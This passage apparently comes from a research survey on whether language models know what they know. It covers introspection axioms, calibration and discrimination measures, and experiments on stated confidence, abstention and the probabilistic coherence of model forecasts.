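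Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapt this idea to 12 models. They use probes to sort statements into those a model believes, disbelieves or suspends judgement on, and measure how often each belief survives such suppositions. Among beliefs to which a model assigned the same probability, the less stable ones usually shifted more when a user challenged them.

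### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

"I am 70% sure that A" is also a statement about the speaker's own probability, and the speaker can be uncertain about that too. In 1986 Haim Gaifman worked out a theory of such higher-order probabilities. Write pr(A) for the agent's degree of belief in A, and PR for the probabilities it assigns when it may not know its own mind. Miller's principle links the two:

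PR(A | pr(A) = r) = r.

The agent should give A a probability of r on the supposition that its degree of belief in A, pr(A), is r. Its overall probability for A, PR(A), must therefore equal the average of the possible values of pr(A), weighted by how likely each is. In a language model, pr could be the token probability of an answer and PR the confidence that the model states. If the model treats 0.6 and 0.9 as the only possible values of its token probability, and as equally likely, it should state a confidence of 0.75.

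A test of self-knowledge has to check whether a system's reports about its own probabilities are right. *Probability as a Modal Operator* (2013) reports Henry Kyburg's objection that higher-order probabilities are dispensable, because one can always average them into a single ordinary distribution. That average is enough for deciding whether to bet on A, but it cannot show whether the system's reports are right.

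Full introspection leaves no room for such uncertainty:

if P(A) = r, then P(P(A) = r) = 1.

In terms of worlds, the agent's probabilities have to be the same in every world it considers possible. Fagin and Halpern express this by attaching a probability distribution to each world and requiring accessible worlds to share it. According to *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013), Gaifman proved that a strong form of Miller's principle holds in a model exactly when the agent is almost certainly in a state where it is certain of its own probabilities. Van Eijck and Renne build full introspection into their models, so threshold belief satisfies axioms 4 and 5 in them.

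The requirement is demanding, since an agent whose probability is 0.7 has to be certain that the probability is not 0.7001. It is also impossible to meet in a language that allows self-reference. Let L be the sentence "my probability for L is below one half". If the agent's probability for L is below one half, then with full introspection the agent is certain of this, and so certain of L, which makes the probability 1, a contradiction. If the probability is one half or more, the agent is certain that L is false, which makes the probability 0, again a contradiction.

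A weaker form of introspection is possible. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them as it computes. If its probability for a sentence is clearly inside or clearly outside a given range, the algorithm becomes nearly certain which is the case. This is not guaranteed near the edges of the range. These uncertain margins shrink towards zero as the computation continues, but they need not reach zero at any finite stage.

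### What a fallible system can achieve

Suppose nothing in a system's internal state distinguishes some questions it gets wrong from some it gets right. The system must then give the same report for both. If it reports "I know", the report is false for the wrong answers, which violates axioms T and 5. If it reports "I don't know", it denies knowledge it has, which violates axiom 4. No way of reporting on these questions can therefore fully satisfy all three axioms. The collapse of belief into knowledge in Ramona's case leads to a similar limit by a different argument. A fallible system can be only approximately right about its own knowledge, and making it more cautious reduces false claims of knowledge but increases false denials.

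Reports about belief are different because their truth depends only on the system. A program that stores its probability for A and computes "I believe A" from that number satisfies axioms 4 and 5 for belief, no matter how often it is wrong about A. It also satisfies axiom D if its probabilities are coherent and the threshold for belief is at least one half. These axioms are not guaranteed to hold for self-referential sentences such as L.

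A language model's design does not tie its words to a stored number in this way. The model produces the answer and the report as separate pieces of text, and training may make them match only roughly. An engineer can make the match exact by adding a program that reads the token probability and prints it, but the report then comes from that program.

A language model generates each answer separately, so closure and consistency across many answers also require something outside the model. Fierro and colleagues describe systems with a "belief bank", which stores a model's earlier answers and uses an optimization program to make them more consistent. The result is still approximate, because the bank checks only a sample of the consequences.

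Rules of this kind can make reports consistent without making them more accurate. Agolli illustrates this with an invented agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions, 100 of them by sound reasoning. A reliable reviewer has warned against all 1,000, but an internal signal leads the agent to keep 140, 95 of them sound. The agent cannot use that signal when it assesses its own conclusions, but it still judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly. However, it rejects 101 of the 140 it kept, including 57 sound ones. A rule that withdraws every conclusion the agent rejects in its self-assessment would remove the conflict but discard more sound conclusions than unsound ones.

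The opposite rule, which makes the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, is just as consistent but loses a useful warning. Of the kept conclusions that the self-assessment rejected, 44 in 101 were unsound, compared with 1 in 39 of those it approved. Agolli recommends checking the conclusion when there is a conflict. The example proves that agreement alone is a poor measure of improvement, although no study has yet shown that a real model is built like this agent.

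A model can also learn a rule about which sentences sound wrong. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly recognized the oddity, but their written reasoning suggested that they were applying what they had learned about this well-known paradox rather than working out what the speaker believed. A model that never asserts such sentences may therefore have learned nothing about its own state.

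An external rule makes reports more accurate when it adds information that the system lacked or did not use. For example, a program that tests every number a model claims to know is prime will block the claim that 8,051 is prime. Axiom T then holds for every such claim the program lets through, however poorly the model judges its own arithmetic.

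## Experiments on confidence and abstention

Most experimenters ask a model how sure it is of an answer, or read off the probability it assigns to the answer, rather than asking whether it knows. They then compare that number with whether the answer is right. The rates for "I know" and "I don't know" do not apply directly to such numbers, so these experiments use other measures.

### Calibration and discrimination

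Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and attaches one of three levels of confidence to each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 0 points |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 30 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

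ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − confidence| = 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14,

where n is the number of answers at one level and N is the total. If a system uses many different numbers, researchers first sort them into bins, usually ten, and the result depends somewhat on how they draw the bins.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,616 of them and the two tie in 608, so AUROC is (1,616 + 608/2) / 2,400 = 0.80. Perfect discrimination would give 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.5.

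A second system could also get 60 answers right but assign 60% confidence to every answer. Its ECE would be zero, so it would be perfectly calibrated. But every pair of right and wrong answers would be tied, so its AUROC would be 0.5, and a user could not tell from its confidence which 40 answers are wrong.

The difference affects abstention. If the first system answers only when its confidence is 90%, it gives 40 answers, and 36 are right. It abstains on 36 of the 40 questions it would get wrong, which is a negative-introspection rate of 90%. It also abstains on 24 questions it would get right. No threshold helps the second system. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If an engineer replaces each "70%" from the first system with "50%", and each "50%" with "20%", its ECE falls to zero. Its AUROC stays at 0.80 because the answers are still ranked in the same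 order by confidence.

A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The first system scores 0.20 and the second scores 0.24.

### Signal-detection measures

AUROC can mislead when researchers compare systems of different ability. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that a system's skill at a task limits the information it has for judging its own answers. They use signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to human perception and judgement. In a task with two possible answers, d′ measures how well the system tells the two kinds of item apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence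 ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the ratings use all the information behind the answers, while a lower ratio means that some of it is lost.

One study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The ratio used to measure how efficiently a model judges its own answers was between 0.5 and 1 in every case. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′, which measures performance on the task itself, was more than twice that of either other model, but its ratio was not clearly higher.

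According to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), this ratio is unsuitable for open questions such as "Who wrote this book?" Such questions do not offer two alternatives, so researchers have to calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1. Cacioli instead measures how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. On trivia questions, token probability reduced this uncertainty by 15% to 30% for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was least informative about science and technology for every model. AUROC, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, ranked the models in the same order.

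Abstention helped Llama 3 Instruct more than it helped Gemma 2. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest token probability, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, and Llama 3 Instruct's rose from 58% to 83%. A user who can accept no answer to half the questions would therefore do better with Llama 3 Instruct, even though it is less accurate overall.

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. This was largely due to a grading error. The automatic grader often rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence, and missed 53% of one model's right answers. After a correction, the relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found a smaller problem of the same kind in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence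 in Language Models*. Checking their grader by hand raised the measured accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 92%, and that of DeepSeek Flash from 86% to 91%. When a grader marks a confident right answer wrong, it is counted as a confident error, so careless grading makes models seem more overconfident than they are.

### Early experiments, 2022 and 2023

Most current methods come from a few papers on models that are now obsolete. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied two probabilities that a model assigns. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is true, and P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They summarized their conclusion in the title, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence in words.

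In 2023 Zhangyue Yin and colleagues tested whether models recognise questions that they cannot answer. Katherine Tian and colleagues asked models to state the probability that their answers were correct. For models tuned on human feedback, the stated number was often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that this result came from closed models answering short questions in English, and that the one open model tested, Llama 2, gave mixed results. Miao Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually too high, and that no single way of asking for it worked best in every case.

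### Stated confidence in newer models

Language models are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 59%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

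Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculate the true probability from US government life tables. Confidence rose too little as the range widened, from an average of 34% for the one-year range to 81% for the 20-year range, while the true probability rose from about 10% to 92%.

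People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. A researcher can therefore find overconfidence or underconfidence in the same model by choosing different questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which larger models showed the hard-easy effect and smaller ones were overconfident throughout.

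The confidence that small models report often gives almost no information about whether their answers are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when just asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems, and that the models' confidence stayed high on wrong answers.

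Larger models do better on a test that includes questions nobody could answer without special access. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some required mathematics or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others asked for facts such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Random guessing with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

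On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually gave a confidence of 25%, which means "I don't know" on this scale, but they guessed right more than 25% of the time. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on the spatial and word questions. A plausible reason is that a question about a kiosk is easy to recognise as unanswerable from its wording, while a request for the fifth word of a chapter looks like one that a well-read system might answer.

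Refusals complicate the results because most refusals on the word questions cited copyright, which doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored all refusals as random guesses, at 25%. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. Those replies were a tiny share of their data but the closest thing in it to plain reports of ignorance.

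Good averages can also hide cases where a model is often wrong but still confident. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to decide whether invented patients had probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems from depression. The model was right 94% of the time, with average confidence of 78% and an AUROC of 0.88. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs, accuracy fell to 44% while confidence was still 73%. These last two figures are rough because they come from only nine trials, built from three cases.

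### Numbers, scales and prompts

Models use only a small part of the confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. For each model, three numbers made up at least 78% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, replies still clustered near the top, although a given number meant something different.

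Gemini 3.1 Pro had very different results in two studies. Its preview version tied for the best Brier score among 15 models in ConfidenceBench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-worst calibration error of the six models in Dai and Wang's test. The gap is probably due to the studies' different questions, prompts and measures rather than the model itself, but nobody has yet varied these one at a time for this model.

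Dai and Wang also report that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100. On the shorter scale, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, they calculate both quantities from confidence and correctness, a practice Cacioli criticises. The clustering is well established, but the advantage of the shorter scale needs to be confirmed with a measure such as AUROC.

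Small changes in wording also affect the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again, once by paraphrasing the request and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Depending on the model and wording, confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A system that abstains below 80% would therefore withhold or release some answers only because the request was worded differently.

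### Words, token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probability is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that much of the comparison depends on where the probability is measured. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. After each model gave an answer and a stated confidence, they kept both fixed and measured the probability of that answer after different pieces of text.

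Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question, well below the 0.70 of stated confidence. After the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, its AUROC was 0.76, higher than that of stated confidence. The average probability of an answer rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, probably because a model divides probability among short answers, full sentences and other openings after a bare question, but mainly among short answers after a request for a guess.

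Changing the context clearly reversed which measure had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations. The ranking by AUROC reversed equally often, and a similar shift appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions may therefore have measured different things. An engineer who wants a model to abstain when token probability is low should set the threshold under the prompt the model will use.

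Comparisons can also be unequal when only one measure has been corrected. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the ECE of stated confidence in four models was between 0.16 and 0.27, against 0.03 to 0.11 for token probability, but the researchers had already rescaled the token probabilities to fit the models' accuracy. When they corrected stated confidence using a separate set of questions, its ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The raw stated confidence was poorly scaled, which this kind of correction can fix.

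Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They found little difference, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. They warn against relying on the comparison because the models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of "C" as its answer is high whether or not C is right.

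Repeating a question gives another sign of whether a model knows the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, from which a user could have told that it had no settled answer. But agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge than disagreement is of ignorance. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 trivia questions, then collected three more answers to each. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, while agreement had only 0.79 and 0.77. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. In the logic's terms, repetition can reveal that a model lacks a view, but not that it has a stable false belief. Because the models made so few errors, however, the AUROC values could easily change on another set of questions.

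Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, had models with up to 12 billion parameters choose among versions of a factual statement, such as different places of death for the same person. They worded each fact in five ways and scored confidence as the average probability of the chosen answer, counting zero when a wording produced a different answer. This reduced the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.048 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.154 to 0.024 for the older OPT 6.7B. The stricter definition of knowledge used by Calderon and colleagues also requires stable answers across wordings, so this score comes closer to that definition than a single probability does.

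### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.04 for five reasoning models and 0.15 for six others. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the first group and 0.48 for the second. The models in the two groups also differ in size and age, since the second group includes Claude Haiku 3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Two DeepSeek models with the same base allow a closer comparison. R1, which reasons, had an ECE of 0.03, and V3 had 0.12.

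GPT-5 allows a cleaner test because users can change its reasoning effort. In ConfidenceBench, its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). The score also depends on how often the answers are correct, so the improvement may come partly from better answers rather than better judgement of them.

Other studies found that more reasoning can harm calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Going from low to high reasoning raised calibration error on these questions by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This shows that more reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. It doesn't show that reasoning makes calibration worse overall, because the selection leaves out questions on which more reasoning rightly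 increased confidence.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its reasoning budget grew. Its excess confidence on statements about climate rose from 6 to 21 percentage points when the budget increased from zero to 384 tokens (short pieces of text). But the model was estimating how confident experts were in each statement rather than judging its own answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test in which training for reasoning made models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

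These results are compatible. A model can work out a life expectancy step by step, and the same steps indicate how uncertain the estimate is. When a question has no answer, or the model lacks a fact, more steps may only produce more reasons for a guess. No study here tests this explanation directly, but it fits the difference in results between the question sets better than a general claim that reasoning helps or harms.

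### African languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. Grimbly tested open models on 500 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 16 African languages. For seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. For stated confidence, it was 0.71 and 0.54, the latter barely above chance. The two measures were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43 for token probability.

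Poor discrimination greatly reduces the share of questions a model can answer. Suppose a model abstains on questions in an African language until its error rate on the rest is as low as on the full English test. If it used token probability to decide which questions to answer, it could answer only 7.6% of them. With the same answers but perfect discrimination between right and wrong ones, it could answer 51%. Recalibration reduced the ECE of token probability from 0.43 to about 0.05 but barely changed the share it could answer, because the answers were still ranked in the same order.

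Part of the drop may come from the questions being harder for the models in the African languages. The models answered only half as many correctly as in English, and their confidence was also poor at separating right from wrong answers on hard English questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly limited the English questions to a harder subset that matched the accuracy in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But questions matched on their difficulty in English may still be harder for the model in Wolof, so neither comparison can separate weaker self-assessment from weaker understanding of the language.

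### Predicting success at a task

An agent that writes code or runs a business process needs to predict whether it can do a job before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this ability in three experiments with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. More capable Claude models did better on both measures, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

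In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each offer. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The model could see earlier offers and their results, so it could learn from them.

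Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline more offers and by the fifth was accepting about half. Its AUROC did not improve, but it could already tell good prospects from bad ones to some extent, so its profits rose as it became more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, despite the failures they had seen. Their decisions would have roughly maximised their expected benefit if those predictions had been right, so the main fault was in the predictions.

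In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 real software problems, using tools up to 70 times per problem. After each tool use, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the work went on, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, but it also rose slowly on those they would not. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at solving the problems, became much less overconfident. After submitting their solutions, four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures clearly better than they had at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which is consistent with the doubts about reasoning on question sets. The first two experiments could not test this because the researchers had to switch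 reasoning off to stop models from solving a task while estimating their chances.

### What the correlation leaves open

Across these experiments, answers given with higher confidence are usually more likely to be right. Users can therefore check the riskiest answers first, even if nobody can explain the link. But the experiments cover only particular models, questions and prompts. Developers have since released stronger models than any tested here, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest tested, answered only 99 questions. Most studies of token probability use open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, because companies often do not release these probabilities for their largest models. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models judge their own answers better. In ConfidenceBench, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but in the programming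 experiments, greater ability often did not come with better self-assessment.

A correlation between confidence and correctness also does not show why the two are related. A model might be estimating how well it knows a particular answer, or it might be responding to features of the question, such as an obscure subject, that make any model likely to err. A program that used only those features could achieve an AUROC well above 0.5 on a mixed set of questions without access to anything the model knows.

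Two results suggest that question difficulty accounts for part of the link. In Grimbly's study, AUROC for English fell almost to chance when only the hardest questions remained. Kim and Kang kept the question the same and asked models to rate either the right answer or a plausible wrong answer from another model. On average, the models were only about 6 percentage points more confident in the right answer, and in 22% of the pairs they were less confident in it. Both studies used small or medium-sized models, so larger ones may differ. To find out what a model's confidence depends on, researchers have to change its internal state or its knowledge and see whether its reported confidence changes too.

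## Experiments on whether the reports are consistent with one another

Testers can check a model's reports one at a time against an answer key. They can also check sets of reports without a key, because logic and probability constrain which reports can be correct together. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to it lacking support. These add up to more than 1, so a tester can tell that at least one is wrong without examining the claim.

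A consistent system may still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A system that gives 60% to every statement can be perfectly calibrated but is inconsistent, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 120%.

### The rules, and one violation

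Researchers have tested four rules:

- **Complements:** P(p) + P(¬p) = 1.
- **Entailment:** if p implies q, then P(p) ≤ P(q).
- **Total probability:** if exactly one of z₁, …, zₙ is true, then P(X) = Σ P(zᵢ) × P(X | zᵢ), where P(X | zᵢ) is the probability of X on the supposition that zᵢ is true.
- **No sure loss:** no combination of bets at the stated probabilities makes a profit for the bettor whatever happens. Such a combination is called a Dutch book.

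Stated probabilities that avoid sure loss also obey the rules for complements and entailment. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why, using Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a finite set of stated probabilities avoids sure loss exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Such a set therefore satisfies everything that probability theory requires of it.

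In one of Andrews and Sarkar's tests, a model forecast a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave these probabilities in separate conversations:

| Return | Probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so its probability should be 0.7833. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a bettor can buy a ticket on each narrow range for 78.33 cents in total and sell one on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per ticket.

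Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by this guaranteed profit per dollar of tickets, using the most profitable combination of bets. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from a coherent set. Here, the probabilities would become coherent if those of the two narrow ranges were raised and that of the wide one lowered, each by 0.011.

### Results for probabilities

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested complements and entailment on seven models of the time, including GPT-4o. They used 517 uncertain claims, each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. When they simply asked for a probability, the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 72% of cases on average, and in 59% for GPT-4o. The narrower version received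 a lower probability than the original only 58% of the time. This last result probably understates the models' consistency, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and models tend to repeat a few round numbers.

Some newer models do much better with complements. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule almost perfectly. In their own experiment, the result depended on how they obtained the probability. They asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should sum to 1. When they were taken from the token probabilities, the sum was off by 0.29 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs "no" was the more likely answer to both questions. When the model stated its probabilities in its reply, the average error was 0.12. Dies and colleagues also checked probabilities decoded from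 the internal states of 12 models. These were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 possible returns for each of 100 combinations of share and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. When they varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, its incoherence rose if the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. It rose most if the user offered a gut feeling of 70% or expressed optimism about the share, and some irrelevant remarks increased it about tenfold. Random variation explained little of the model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

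When the model received all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence among its probabilities almost disappeared.

Training on text can encourage a model to give inconsistent answers in separate conversations. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this for a simple case. Suppose that half of all authors assert p and half deny it, and that those who assert it write 80% of the formal texts but only 20% of the informal ones. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give p a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. If the model traded bets on p at these probabilities, a bettor could buy at 0.2, sell at 0.8 and make a certain profit of 0.6. The probabilities differ because style is good evidence of who wrote a text, even though the style of a user's question is not evidence about p.

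Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven recent models, using facts that the models had to infer. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and its track record gives some indication of which. The correct probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Its overall probability of closing is therefore

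0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the plant with the value computed from its other answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent. All seven models did well on straightforward calculations. The largest gaps came from items that linked several claims and described the sources only in words such as "almost always correct". Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent.

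Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but when the questions were reworded, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, which suggests that its judgements really conflict.

### Questions with several steps

Matta and colleagues found that a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters became less confident on 31% of two-step questions when it was given the answer to the first step. They measured confidence as the share of 16 answers that agreed. To say where the director of a certain film was born, for example, a model has to identify the director and then recall the birthplace. If the user supplies the director's name, only the second step remains, so one might expect the model's confidence not to fall.

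Matta and colleagues count every such drop as a violation of the entailment rule, but some may be reasonable. A model may have the wrong director in mind and be able to give that person's birthplace. Its confidence should then fall when it is told the right name. The 31% therefore probably includes mistakes about the first step as well as real incoherence.

The model's stated confidence dropped on only 4.9% of the questions, mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. A different check showed that its stated probabilities for incompatible answers to the same question, which should sum to 1, missed that total by about 5 on average. A model that was nearly certain of each of six incompatible answers would miss by that much.

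Developers may estimate an agent's chance of completing a task with several steps by multiplying its confidence in each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that this estimate can be wrong even when the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a single coin toss decides both steps of a task, so that each step succeeds half the time. The task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails, but multiplying gives one quarter in both cases. The correct calculation multiplies the probability that the first step succeeds by the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did.

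### Whether incoherence predicts error

Incoherent probabilities always contain some avoidable error. If a forecast assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. The sum of the squared errors then falls from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. The improvement is 0.045 either way, so one can make the correction without knowing whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy extends an older proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set improves the Brier score in every possible outcome.

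Less coherent models also tend to be less accurate. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91. The accuracy ranking is less certain than this figure suggests, because the Brier scores differed little and some of the models' training data may have included the share prices. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Daniel Paleka and colleagues in which consistency also predicted forecast accuracy.

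The relationship also holds within each of Potash's seven models. Questions with a larger gap between the direct and computed probabilities had larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was wide as when it was narrow. This is partly arithmetic, since two different estimates of the same probability cannot both be right. A user who does not know the answer can still treat a wide gap as a warning.

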